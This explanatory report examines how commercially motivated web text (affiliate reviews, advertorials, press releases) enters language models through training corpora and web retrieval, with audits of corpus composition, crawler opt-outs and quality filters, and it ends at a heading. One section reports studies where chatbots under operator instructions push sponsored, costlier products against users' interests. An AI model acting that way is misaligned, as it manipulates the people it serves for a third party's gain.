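# How commercially motivated web text in training corpora shapes what language models assert

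## Commercial web text and how it reaches a model's answers

Commercial text is web text whose author or publisher gains if the reader buys, signs up or clicks. It includes product reviews that earn commissions, paid articles, press releases and many company blogs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn to write from very large collections of text, most of it from the web. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. Commercial text can therefore influence an answer through the model's training, long before the conversation, or through a web search after the user asks a question.

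Suppose someone asks a chatbot which mattress to buy. Many web pages answer that question, and many of their publishers earn money when a reader follows the advice. For example, *The Best Mattresses of 2026*, published by the National Council on Aging (NCOA), a US nonprofit, has the sentence "The best mattress overall is the Helix Midnight Luxe" near the top, below a notice that commissions from affiliate links help fund NCOA. An affiliate link contains a code that identifies the site that sent the buyer, so the seller can pay that site a share of the sale. The notice doesn't include any brand names or commission rates. If the chatbot replies that the Helix Midnight Luxe is the best mattress for most people, the claim could have got from the review into the reply in two ways.

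### Through training

A language model estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the model's weights to make that token slightly more probable. The weights are billions of numbers that hold everything the model retains from its training.

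The text comes mostly from crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save copies. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) names Common Crawl as a web dataset that developers often use for training. Developers then filter the copies with rules or classifiers to remove spam, duplicates and low-quality text. The remaining text is the pretraining corpus.

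If the mattress page passes the filter, its sentence becomes training text, and training on it makes the model slightly more likely to follow "The best mattress overall is the" with "Helix". The update is the same whether the writer slept on the mattress for a month, paraphrased the maker's brochure or stood to earn a commission. The notice about commissions may also enter the corpus, and a model may well learn that pages opening with such a notice tend to praise something, but it will not necessarily discount the praise.

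A commercial claim on one page among billions has little effect on a model's answers, but a claim repeated across many sites might have more. *Consumer Choice on the Internet*, an essay by the US product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, describes publishers who recommend products they have never tested by rewording marketing copy and Amazon listings. Other sites then carry the same recommendations. The essay argues that when many sites mirror a bad review, its conclusion becomes more ingrained in a model's responses. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure the effect.

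After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The developer then trains it further, typically on sample dialogues and people's ratings of its answers. This training can change how the chatbot handles a shopping question, such as whether it names one mattress, lists five or asks about back pain first. The product names it can recall probably still come mostly from pretraining. When web search is off, the model answers from memory, using only its weights.

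### Through web search

In the other route, web text reaches the model as input rather than through its weights. The chatbot system sends a query to a search engine, adds the text of the matching pages to the user's question, and has the model answer based on both. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The NCOA sentence is now part of that input, so the model could recommend the Helix Midnight Luxe even if the product was absent from its training data.

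Answers that use web search can change sooner than answers from memory. If NCOA picked another mattress tomorrow, a search answer could change that day, but an answer from memory would stay the same until the developer trained or updated the model. A search answer can also link to its source, whereas an answer from memory has no source page for a user to open.

Text in a model's input can change its recommendations without changing its weights. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes a controlled test of 12 models on 33 physician-written clinical cases. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The models were the same with and without the advertisement, so the difference must come from the input. An advertisement is more direct than a web review, so the effect of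 a review may not be the same size.

What a model finds through search depends on what ranks well, and much of what ranks well in product search is commercial. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) examined search results for 7,392 product-review queries. Most of the high-ranking reviews used affiliate marketing, according to the opening passage of 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network that places promotional articles for clients, reports that the top-ranked sites for "best X" queries in that earlier work were 31% magazines, 31% web shops and 16% review farms, which are sites that produce reviews in bulk. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the research "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the quality of search as a whole. That objection is fair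 for search as a whole, but product reviews are what a chatbot will look for when someone asks it about mattresses.

It is often hard to tell from the outside whether a chatbot's recommendation came from its training or from pages it had just retrieved. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the firm Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky shops, such as sites impersonating real retailers, turned up in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These percentages alone do not separate recommendations that came from training from those that came from retrieval. Citations do not settle the question either, since a model can favour a brand because of its training and then cite whichever retrieved page agrees. The simplest check is to ask the same question with web search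 off.

### Who writes the text, and who pays

In an affiliate review, the seller pays the publisher only when a reader buys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), the US consumer-protection agency, gives the example of a coffee lover who reviews coffee makers on a blog. The blogger writes independently of the manufacturers, links to shops and receives a portion of each sale. Nobody dictates the verdict, but the blogger earns more from a recommendation that leads to a sale than from one that talks the reader out of buying, and earns nothing from a coffee maker sold without an affiliate programme.

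Mattress reviewers and companies have fought over this arrangement in court. InsideHook's *The Story Behind Why Casper Sued a Mattress Blogger*, which draws on reporting by Fast Company, recounts that Casper, an online seller, was among the first in its trade to offer commissions and later declined to renew them with all mattress bloggers. Derek Hales, who ran the review site Sleepopolis, wrote after 18 months of reviewing that he could no longer recommend Casper, and added a box to the page that pointed readers to four other companies. In April 2016 Casper sued the owners of Sleepopolis and two other review sites for false advertising. The account of *Casper Sleep, Inc. v. Hales* (2016) records that Hales had disclosed his affiliate relationships in at least three places on the site. In *Casper Sleep, Inc. v. Mitcham* (2016), Casper alleged that another reviewer had implied he was unbiased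 while collecting commissions from many of its competitors, and the court let some of the claims go forward. Hales may have sincerely changed his mind, but neither a reader nor a language model could tell from the wording of the review alone.

Reviewers tend to disclose that they earn a commission, but not how much. A reviewer named Trapskin, whom Casper also sued, told the Star Tribune that his affiliate contracts forbid him to reveal what each brand pays (*Online mattress makers and reviewers are too close for comfort*). Readers may therefore know that every brand on a list pays the reviewer, but not which one pays most.

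A self-promotional listicle is an article in list form, such as "10 best mattresses", in which the publisher ranks its own product. The seller pays for the writing and profits from the sales, so no money needs to change hands between companies. Some sellers publish these lists openly on their own blogs, while others use sites that look independent. The mattress maker Amerisleep owned two ranking and review sites with ".org" addresses and no Amerisleep branding. BBB National Programs' *NAD Recommends Amerisleep Discontinue or Modify 'Native Advertising' Websites SleepJunkie.org and SavvySleeper.org* (2020) describes how the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body examined the sites after a complaint from Casper. Both sites carried a notice of the affiliation, but the body found it too inconspicuous and concluded that no disclosure could correct the impression of independence that the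 format gave. Amerisleep disagreed but said it would make clear that the sites included advertising.

An advertorial is paid promotion in the style of editorial content. The advertiser pays the publication up front, whether or not anyone buys. In its guide to native advertising, the FTC gives the hypothetical example of a kitchen cabinet company that pays a lifestyle magazine to produce "10 Must-Haves for a Great Kitchen". The layout matches the magazine's other articles, and most of the pictures show the sponsor's cabinets. A list of beautiful holiday destinations sponsored by a shoe company is not an advertorial in this sense, because it doesn't promote the company's shoes.

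A press release is an announcement that a company writes about itself, or hires an agency to write, and offers to news outlets. The company often pays a distribution service to send it. Outlets that reprint it usually get free material but no fee. The same flattering sentences can then appear on many sites, under the names of publications that had no part in writing them.

Any of these kinds of text can involve search engine optimization (SEO), which means writing or arranging a page so that search engines rank it higher, whoever sponsored it. The publisher pays writers or an agency, not the search engine, and recovers the cost through commissions, advertising or its own sales. Much SEO is harmless, and Fortune notes that its supporters see it as a way for small businesses without large advertising budgets to be found. *Spam policies for Google web search* permits affiliate links if the publisher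 marks them properly, but classifies keyword stuffing and mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings as spam. Google also counts advertorials as link spam when the advertiser pays for links that raise its own site's ranking. Such advertorials are intended partly for a ranking algorithm. Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses in its search engine, a practice close to what marketers call generative engine optimization.

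### Accuracy is only part of the concern

Commercial text can still be accurate, and a model trained without any would learn little about mattresses. Consumer Reports' *Best Mattresses of 2026, Lab-Tested and Reviewed* is based on laboratory tests, though the organisation may earn a commission when readers shop through its links. Consumer Reports is itself concerned about untested affiliate reviews in training data. NCOA reports that more than 2,500 hours of work went into its picks. Sellers also tend to know their own products best, and for many products the maker's page is the best source for dimensions or materials.

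Text that would pass a fact-check is a harder problem. For example, every factual statement in a list of ten mattresses may be correct, but the publisher may earn a commission on all ten and leave out an equally good eleventh whose maker pays none. This is bias through selection. The list may also mislead through emphasis, by giving each cooling cover a paragraph and the fee for returning a mattress half a sentence. If the publisher doesn't disclose the commissions, it also has an undisclosed interest. A chatbot that was trained on this list or retrieved it could repeat it accurately and still steer the buyer.

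US regulators treat the commercial interest behind a claim as important in its own right. The FTC considers a misleadingly formatted advertisement deceptive even when its claims about the product are true, because knowing that something is an advertisement affects how much weight people give it. In answers to common questions about endorsements, FTC staff similarly advise paid reviewers to disclose the payment even if the review lists the product's bad points.

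This reasoning assumes that readers can see the notice and adjust for it. Visitors to the NCOA page can, but someone who gets "the Helix Midnight Luxe is the best mattress for most people" from a chatbot may never see that the original sentence had a commission behind it. When the chatbot uses web search, the user can follow a link to the source if there is one. When it answers from memory, it gives neither a link nor a notice, and it states the claim in the same tone as a settled fact like the boiling point of water.

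### Promotion on the operator's instructions

A chatbot may also promote a product because its operator, the company that runs it, told it to. The operator can favour sponsors through the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before every conversation. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations where the company's incentives conflicted with the user's interests. Most models put the company first in many of these situations, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product at almost twice the price in 83% of cases. In an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book when a chatbot had instructions to promote it, compared with 22.4% when a conventional search page placed sponsored books near the top.

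These results concern obedience to instructions and are not evidence about training text. This is especially clear in the book experiment, where the researchers picked the sponsored titles at random, so on average the models' training gave them no more reason to like those books than the others. A user's instructions can also counteract the operator's. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that about thirty tokens added on the user's side removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in all twelve models tested, although it makes an exception for harmful sponsored products.

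Advertisements can also appear next to an answer without changing its text. As of May 2026, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI was testing advertisements below ChatGPT's responses for some users of its free and cheaper plans. Anyone trying to trace a recommendation back to the pretraining corpus would need to rule out promotion inside the answer instead, by testing the model with web search off and under a system prompt whose contents they know.

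## How much commercial text pretraining corpora contain

Leading AI laboratories do not publish their pretraining corpora, so outsiders cannot count the commercial text that went into ChatGPT or Gemini. Every figure comes from open corpora, which researchers build mostly from Common Crawl and release publicly. These are probably a fair guide to the closed corpora, which also consist mainly of crawled web pages. But a laboratory can run its own crawler, license text from publishers, or change the proportions of what it collects. Meta briefly mentions using classifiers to cut back "over-represented" text when it trained Llama 3, as Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) note in *Organize the Web*.

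Whether a text is commercial depends on who gains from it, and an auditor who has only a page's text and web address can't see the publisher's contracts. Auditors therefore count something easier to observe, such as the page's format, its apparent purpose, how promotional it sounds, or the kind of website it sits on, and these measures produce quite different results.

### Page formats in a cleaned crawl

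The most detailed count comes from WebOrganizer, a system that Wettig and colleagues built to sort web pages by topic and format. They started with 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and kept 200 billion, about an eighth, after removing noisy pages with simple rules and then removing duplicates. Their percentages describe only the cleaned text, so the commercial share of the raw crawl could be higher or lower. The cleaning rules look at surface features such as average word length and repeated words, so they probably catch keyword-stuffed pages more often than competent sales copy. Removing duplicates can also change that share, because the corpus may keep only one copy of a press release that fifty sites reprinted.

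To label the pages, Wettig and colleagues wrote definitions of 24 formats, such as "tutorial", "news article" and "product page". They gave Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, these definitions along with each page's address and text, and asked it to pick the one format that best matched the page's style, purpose and origin. If a page mixed formats, the model had to pick the most prominent. Running such a large model over 200 billion tokens would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate its choices, first on a million labels from a cheaper Llama model and then on 80,000 labels from the large one. The small model then labelled the whole corpus.

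On pages held back from training, the small model chose the same format as the large one 91.8% of the time. This figure covers only the 79% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident, and agreement is presumably lower on the rest, which are more ambiguous. Even on the high-confidence pages, agreement fell to 80.5% for the format the small model handled worst. The large model also changed its own answer on about 3% of these pages when the researchers shuffled the order of the options and examples. The researchers reviewed samples of the large model's labels while refining the definitions, but the 91.8% measures agreement between two models, and human readers might disagree with both.

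Errors of this size matter most for small categories. If the small model mislabeled 1% of the tokens in all the other formats as "spam and ads", that category would grow from 2.2% of the corpus to about 3.2%, an increase of almost half. A large category such as product pages would hardly change.

Five of the formats look at least partly commercial:

| Format | Share of corpus | What else the label takes in |
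|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5% | Products in a wide sense, such as university course descriptions |
| Organisational news | 3.4% | Announcements from universities, government agencies and charities |
| Listicle | 3.1% | Lists with nothing to sell |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | Pages with no apparent purpose |
| Organisational "about" page | 1.7% | Self-descriptions by public bodies and charities |

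A narrow definition of commercial text, limited to the formats most plainly meant to sell something (product pages and spam/ads), covers 13.7% of the cleaned English crawl, or about 27 billion tokens. A wider definition that includes all five formats covers 21.9%, or about 44 billion tokens.

Product pages alone are the second-largest format in the corpus, behind personal blogs (22.9%) and ahead of news articles (9.0%). Their share is more than three times that of "knowledge articles" (3.6%), the category for neutral reference pages like those on Wikipedia. These figures describe the corpus before a developer applies a quality filter, which usually reduces the share of product pages.

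Both totals include some text that isn't commercial. A chemistry department's course catalogue counts towards the narrow definition, and a health ministry's announcement about vaccines counts towards the wide one. The labels give no way to subtract these pages. The commercial text that the totals leave out is probably a more serious problem, because WebOrganizer has no category for the kind of page that matters most when someone asks a chatbot what to buy.

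### Where the affiliate reviews went

An affiliate review can fall under several of WebOrganizer's 24 formats. A ranking like NCOA's list of the best mattresses fits the definition of a listicle. A coffee lover's post that tests machines and links to shops looks like a personal blog, which WebOrganizer defines as an individual relating experiences and opinions. A short verdict on a single product could pass for a user review, although that category is meant for posts on sites like Yelp and TripAdvisor. Of these three formats, even the wide total includes only listicles.

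The best evidence of an affiliate review is the link itself, but WebOrganizer classifies pages from extracted text, where, according to its instructions, hyperlinks are not visible. The text may still include a disclosure such as "we may earn a commission", but none of the format definitions uses payment as a criterion.

Personal blogs, listicles and user reviews together make up 27.9% of the corpus. Most of that is surely noncommercial, such as posts about holidays, children and baking, but the category is so large that even a small commercial fraction would matter. If a tenth of the personal-blog text consisted of affiliate reviews, it would add 2.3 percentage points to the commercial total, more than the whole spam category. The wide estimate would rise from 21.9% to 24.2%. The one-tenth is only an illustration, and the real fraction could be much smaller.

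Other commercial text falls under formats whose names don't identify it as commercial. The "content listing" format, 7.9% of the corpus, mixes product catalogues with site maps and pages of news headlines. The classifier will probably label an advertorial "news article" or "nonfiction writing", because advertorials are designed to look like these formats and the small print disclosing that they are advertising is easy to miss.

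Studies of search results, such as the one by Bevendorff and colleagues, can't fill the gap because search engines show what ranks well, whereas a crawler also collects pages that rank poorly. Unpaid reviewers have less reason to work on their ranking, so affiliate reviews probably make up a smaller share of all the product reviews in a crawl than of those at the top of a search page. Bevendorff and colleagues found a mix of magazines, web shops and review farms at the top, which suggests that the format labels would scatter this material badly. Most pages from the web shops would presumably count as product pages, but the magazines and review farms could fall under almost any of the article formats.

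The corpus-wide average may also not be the most relevant number, because a question about mattresses draws on a different part of a model's training from a question about the Thirty Years' War. WebOrganizer labels topic and format separately, and its "home and hobbies" topic, which includes furniture and appliances, makes up 5.9% of the corpus. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are only weakly related in general, scoring about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that each determines the other. If the two were independent, product pages about home and hobbies would make up 0.7% of the corpus, or about 1.4 billion tokens.

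Commercial text probably makes up a larger share of what a corpus contains about furniture than of the corpus as a whole, because shop pages are more often about furniture than about religion or politics, and the same must be true of listicles and reviews. It could be most of what a corpus contains about many consumer products, even if it is well under a quarter of the whole.

### Purpose and tone

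Linguists also sort web pages by register, a type of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as news, instructions or persuasion. Register is arguably closer to the idea of commercial text than page format is, because it reflects the writer's purpose.

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used register labels to study HPLT v2, an open collection of text from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. They used the deduplicated but otherwise uncleaned English part, because cleaning might remove more of some registers than of others. One of the nine main registers, "informational persuasion", which they describe as advertisements and commercial sites, contains about 421 billion tokens, more than twice the size of the entire WebOrganizer corpus.

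The labels don't give informational persuasion's exact share of the English text, because the register classifier assigns every label that scores at least 0.4, so a document can have one label, several or none. The counts for the nine main registers add up to 2,849 billion tokens, and informational persuasion is 14.8% of that sum. This is close to WebOrganizer's narrow figure of 13.7%, but the agreement may be luck. Any text counted twice makes the percentage too low as a share of labelled text, and the sum leaves out documents without a label. The published counts also have oddities, such as 781 billion tokens for "description" but only 695 billion for "informational description", the register it is a subdivision of.

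This scheme also has trouble with reviews, which it puts in the "opinion" register (about 416 billion tokens) along with opinion blogs and religious sermons. An affiliate review could get both the opinion and persuasion labels if the classifier scored both highly enough, but this is less likely the more the review reads like an honest opinion. The two classification schemes have quite different origins but agree on roughly how much text is openly commercial, and neither reliably identifies reviews that earn commissions.

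A third approach grades how promotional a document is. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, trained small language models to annotate documents on 18 properties, one of which they call commercial bias. It has five grades:

| Grade | What the annotator looks for | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neutral information with no promotional language | Academic paper |
| Minimal | Products appear, but the tone stays balanced | Balanced product review |
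| Moderate | Useful information mixed with promotion | Informative company blog |
| Heavy | Mostly promotion, with some information | Marketing that poses as an article |
| Pure marketing | Nothing of value beyond the promotion | Sales page |

This has advantages over a yes-or-no category. A mattress maker's guide to measuring a bed frame and its announcement of a final clearance sale are both commercial, but a model would learn rather different things from them. The same system can also record several content types for one document, so a page can be both a review and a sales listing, whereas WebOrganizer assigns only one.

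The grades depend on wording, however, and money doesn't always affect the wording. Under the rubric, annotators consider the tone, the main purpose, any call to action, and whether the text mentions alternatives or drawbacks. A list of the ten best mattresses mentions nine alternatives to each one. If the writer also notes that the winner is heavy and a bit expensive, the page could well be graded "minimal", even though the publisher earns a commission on all ten. The "heavy" grade does cover strongly slanted comparisons, so an annotator who notices the slant can mark the page down. But if the slant consists of leaving out an eleventh mattress whose maker pays no commission, the annotator would have to know that mattress exists to notice the omission.

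Idahl and colleagues have released annotations for more than three billion documents. More than half of these documents come from FineWeb-2, an open corpus of non-English web text, and are in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish. Only about 156 million are English web pages, and these had already been filtered for quality because they come from the high-quality portion of another corpus, Nemotron-CC. The annotations are therefore more useful for estimating how commercial the German or Finnish web is than for checking the English figures from WebOrganizer.

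Commercial bias was one of the two properties that differed most among the six languages, even though every language in FineWeb-2 was processed in the same way. The other was information density, meaning how much of a text is substance and how much is padding. Educational value and depth of reasoning varied less. Idahl and colleagues think the differences come from the web itself, which is more commercial in some languages than in others.

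That is plausible, but the annotating model may also judge more harshly in some languages. German and Spanish each made up about 4% of the documents it learned from, while Swedish and Finnish each made up less than 1%, so it may be less reliable in Swedish and Finnish. The researchers acknowledge that models used as judges vary in reliability across languages. They compared their models' annotations with those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 3,000 documents, and their largest model reached an overall agreement score of 0.779, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also note that their models learned from the labels of other frontier models, so all of them could make the same mistakes, and no human annotations were available to reveal this.

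Applying the English estimate of 14% to 22% to other languages would be unwise, because a chatbot that answers in Finnish, for example, may have learned from a noticeably different mix of commercial and other text.

### Counting websites instead of pages

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites behind three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. This audit is older than the others, and the newest page in any of the three corpora dates from June 2023, but it is the only one that used human annotators. They examined the 2,000 sites that contributed the most text to each corpus, and a random sample of 2,000 from the about ten million sites that all three share. For each site they recorded whether it carried automatic advertisements, whether it had a paywall, and one or more purposes it served.

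| Feature of the site | Largest sources | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Carries advertisements | 53.2% | 5.4% |
| Has a paywall | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| News or periodical | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Social media or forum | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| E-commerce | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| Blog | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| Organisation or personal website | 12.7% | 71.2% |

The largest sources look about ten times as commercial as the rest of the web when judged by advertising, but almost no different when judged by e-commerce. Advertising shows how a site makes money, not whether its text is meant to sell something. It is common among the largest sources because half of them are news sites. A newspaper report on a flood is not commercial text just because a car advertisement appears beside it, and text extraction will often drop the advertisement anyway. A mattress maker's own website may carry no outside advertising and so count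 as free of advertisements, although every sentence on it is there to sell mattresses.

The 71.2% of ordinary sites that the audit classed as "organisation or personal" deserve more attention than the 5.4% with advertisements. This group includes the websites of companies, clubs, churches and private individuals, and the audit doesn't separate them. These small sites matter because there are so many. In the WebOrganizer corpus, about 14.7 million sites contributed no more than a thousand documents each, while only about 18,500 contributed more.

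Longpre and colleagues also estimated that e-commerce sites supply 20.0% of the text in C4, 32.6% in RefinedWeb and 17.7% in Dolma, all well above WebOrganizer's 11.5% for product pages. These estimates are extremely uncertain, probably because a few very large shops in a small sample can swing the result. The 95% confidence interval for C4 runs from about 2% to 38%, and the intervals for the other two corpora include zero. The two sources also count differently, so their figures wouldn't have to match even if the estimates were precise. Longpre and colleagues count all the text on a shop's website as e-commerce, including any buying guides, customer reviews and returns policy, while WebOrganizer would spread that text over four or five formats.

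### Opt-outs and what they leave behind

The share of commercial text can also change when corpora lose other kinds of text. Most websites have a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, though the major search engines respect it. After OpenAI and Google announced names for their AI crawlers in 2023, many sites began to disallow them. Longpre and colleagues found that, among the largest sources, the share of news publishers' text from sites that completely disallowed at least one AI-related crawler rose from 3% in April 2023 to nearly 45% in April 2024. Across the whole of each corpus, the share of text under a complete restriction rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7% over the same period.

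News sites, forums and social media drove the increase in crawling restrictions. Longpre and colleagues therefore expected crawls that respect robots.txt to shift towards the websites of organisations and shops. These sites also have different incentives, since a newspaper that sells articles loses out when a chatbot retells them for free, whereas a mattress company should welcome a chatbot repeating its sales pitch.

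WebOrganizer's shares give a rough estimate of how large the shift could be. News articles make up 9.0% of its corpus, and comment sections and forums make up 8.3%. If a new crawl lost 45% of both, the corpus would shrink by 7.8%. Product pages would then rise from 11.5% to about 12.5% of the text, and commercial text under the wide definition would rise from 21.9% to about 23.7%. This estimate is probably high, because it assumes that small news sites and forums block crawlers as often as the largest news publishers do.

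The overall change is fairly modest, but the loss might be greater on particular subjects. News sites and forums cover lawsuits against mattress reviewers and mattresses that sag after eight months, which the maker's website is unlikely to mention. But magazines and newspapers also publish affiliate reviews, so when a large publisher blocks a crawler, the corpus loses some commercial text along with the journalism.

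Sites also block some crawlers more than others. Among the largest sources in C4, sites holding 25.9% of the text had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while sites holding only 13.3% had blocked Common Crawl's. Open corpora built from Common Crawl may therefore change less than those of a lab that runs its own crawler and respects the restrictions.

More recent evidence partly supports the prediction. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 for signals that refuse AI training. Refusals were still rare, ranging from 0.70% of the listed German sites to 3.82% of the Czech ones. Popular sites refused at 3.6 to 13 times the rate of sites outside a ranking of the web's most visited. Of the 131 German sites in the worldwide top 10,000, 31.3% refused. Lawenda also cites a 2026 study by Steinacker-Olsztyn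 and colleagues, in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Large professional publishers are therefore withdrawing while most small websites remain open, and some of the small sites' owners may want to stay visible to AI systems.

Online shops are an exception in some countries, mostly because of settings their owners didn't choose. Many small shops rent their website from an e-commerce platform, which writes the robots.txt file for them. Shoptet, a platform popular with Czech and Slovak shops, refuses AI training by default, and Lawenda found the refusal on 60.3% of its Czech shops and 62.4% of its Slovak ones. On the Polish platform IdoSell, which blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant chooses otherwise, the figure was 95.2%. Shoptet's setting accounts for 78% of all the refusals on the Czech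 list. Without it, the Czech rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to the German one. Archived copies suggest that Shoptet introduced the setting in a single release in August or September 2026, changing it for thousands of shops within weeks.

Shoptet's default is evidence against the idea that shops will stay in training corpora while publishers leave. But the default only states a preference and doesn't stop a crawler from fetching the page, so the shops' text can still enter Common Crawl. It will stay out of training only if the developer honours the request. The default also explicitly allows search engines to use the page, so a Czech shop that refuses training may still influence a chatbot's answer through web search.

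Lists of sites taken from Common Crawl, like the ones in this survey, also miss many refusals, because a site that blocks Common Crawl's own crawler rarely gets onto the list. Lawenda found a refusal rate of 4.30% in a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains, against 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Studies of what crawls contain also miss the sites that refused to be crawled.

The survey counts websites and their stated preferences about AI crawlers, so it can't show how the text itself has changed. A direct test would run the same classifier on Common Crawl snapshots from before mid-2023 and from today, and compare the share of product pages in each. The survey also covers only five countries. Shops elsewhere use other platforms, and if a platform doesn't write a refusal, its shops remain open to AI crawlers.

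### Machine-written marketing

Opt-outs reduce the supply of some human writing for training, while language models make it very cheap to produce more marketing. A company that once paid a freelancer for one list of the ten best mattresses can now generate a hundred, worded differently enough that deduplication would not remove them. This has probably increased the amount of commercial text on the web.

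The audits cannot show how much chatbots have changed the amount of commercial text on the web, because some of the corpora are too old. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and RefinedWeb and Dolma end soon after the release, in February and June 2023. The site-level figures from Longpre and colleagues mostly describe web text that people wrote before chatbots were widely available.

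Even in a newer crawl, the classification schemes would not detect a shift toward machine-written text. WebOrganizer labels a list of mattresses a listicle whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the commercial-bias rubric from Idahl and colleagues measures only how promotional a text is. If the share of listicles and product pages doubled, these labels would record the increase but not whether people or machines wrote the additional pages.

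The register scheme has one category for machine output, machine translation. Myntti and colleagues list about 306 billion tokens of it in the English part of HPLT v2, nearly three-quarters as much as the text labelled as informational persuasion. Some of this is presumably shop pages translated for foreign buyers, although the counts don't show how much. Automatically produced text was evidently already common in crawls, but a person probably wrote the original text behind a translation. It is still unknown how much of the newest web text is marketing that a model composed from scratch. Measuring that would require a recent crawl labelled for both authorship and commercial purpose.

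## What quality filters remove and what they keep

Developers discard most of the text that crawlers collect. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) started with 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and kept 3.8 trillion, less than 2%. If commercial text fails the filters more often than other text does, the 14% to 22% commercial share found in a cleaned crawl overstates the share in the final training data. Some kinds of commercial text do fail more often. Which kinds depends on what the filters measure, and the best-documented filters don't measure who profits from a page.

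### Rules about the surface of a page

FineWeb is a 15-trillion-token corpus that the AI company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe its pipeline in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Software extracts the text of each page and drops most menus and boilerplate. A blocklist then removes adult websites, a small classifier removes pages it doesn't recognise as English, and a set of rules removes pages with odd surface features. Most of these rules come from Gopher, an earlier language model. They check document length, word length, repetition, the number of symbols, and whether common words such as "the", "of" and "with" appear.

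A sales pitch in ordinary paragraphs can pass all of these checks, while a shop page with nothing but forty product names and prices may well fail.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, grouped them into 50 topics by vocabulary, and ran a random page from each site through ten filters, including the Gopher rules. The Gopher rules removed 47% of the pages from sites about women's fashion, 42% from sites about furniture and jewellery, and 40% from online stores. They removed only about 20% of the pages from legal, insurance, financial and technology-services sites. Law firms and insurers also want customers, but they tend to write in paragraphs. The researchers read samples from the heavily filtered topics and found lists of product names and specifications, on pages that had probably relied on pictures.

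The study is from 2024 and most of the filters it tested are older, but the Gopher rules remain relevant. FineWeb applies them with their original thresholds, and Li and colleagues adopted rules modelled on them from an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb.

Quality filters also tend to remove crude search-engine spam because it is badly written. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (Bahri, Metzler and colleagues, 2020) scored 500 million Common Crawl pages with a program designed to detect machine-generated text. Pages with high scores were often incoherent, and the worst included keyword-stuffed pages and a moderate number of product pages. The program's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.74, compared with 0.45 for a classifier trained on spam emails. But the human raters judged only whether the text was comprehensible and well written, so a fluent advertorial would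 have received the top rating.

### Duplicates and press releases

The next stage removes near-copies. FineWeb breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity of two documents, *s*, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so the software computes 112 short fingerprints for each document, arranged in 14 groups of eight. It treats two documents as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any group. The probability of this is

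1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which is almost 100% at a similarity of 0.9, about 77% at 0.75, and only 5% at 0.5. The software keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster of duplicates.

Deduplication therefore reduces word-for-word reprints of a press release to about one copy per crawl, but it often misses lightly edited versions. If an outlet replaces one word in every twenty, evenly spaced, each new word changes five of the sequences being compared, so the similarity to the original falls to 0.6 and the probability of a match to about 21%. With one word in ten replaced, the probability is about 0.2%. These figures are for a single pair of documents. A rewrite is more likely to be caught when many versions exist, because FineWeb also puts two documents in the same cluster if both match a third. Even so, deduplication mainly removes copies. When publishers reword manufacturers' marketing text,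 as Consumer Reports describes, it will miss most of the results.

Even exact copies of a page can survive deduplication if they were crawled at different times. Common Crawl publishes its results as a series of snapshots, and FineWeb removes duplicates within each of its 96 snapshots but not across them. A press release that stays online for years could appear once in every snapshot that captured it.

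Penedo and colleagues chose this method after trying to remove duplicates across all the snapshots, which cut the corpus from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but hardly improved the models trained on it. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text they kept was worse than the 90% they removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online and turn up in later snapshots, so strict deduplication deletes them from the old ones and leaves the junk that appeared only once. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters of duplicates, and that it can do harm to remove clusters of fewer than about a hundred, which would include a release on fifty sites.

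### Two classifiers and what they learned

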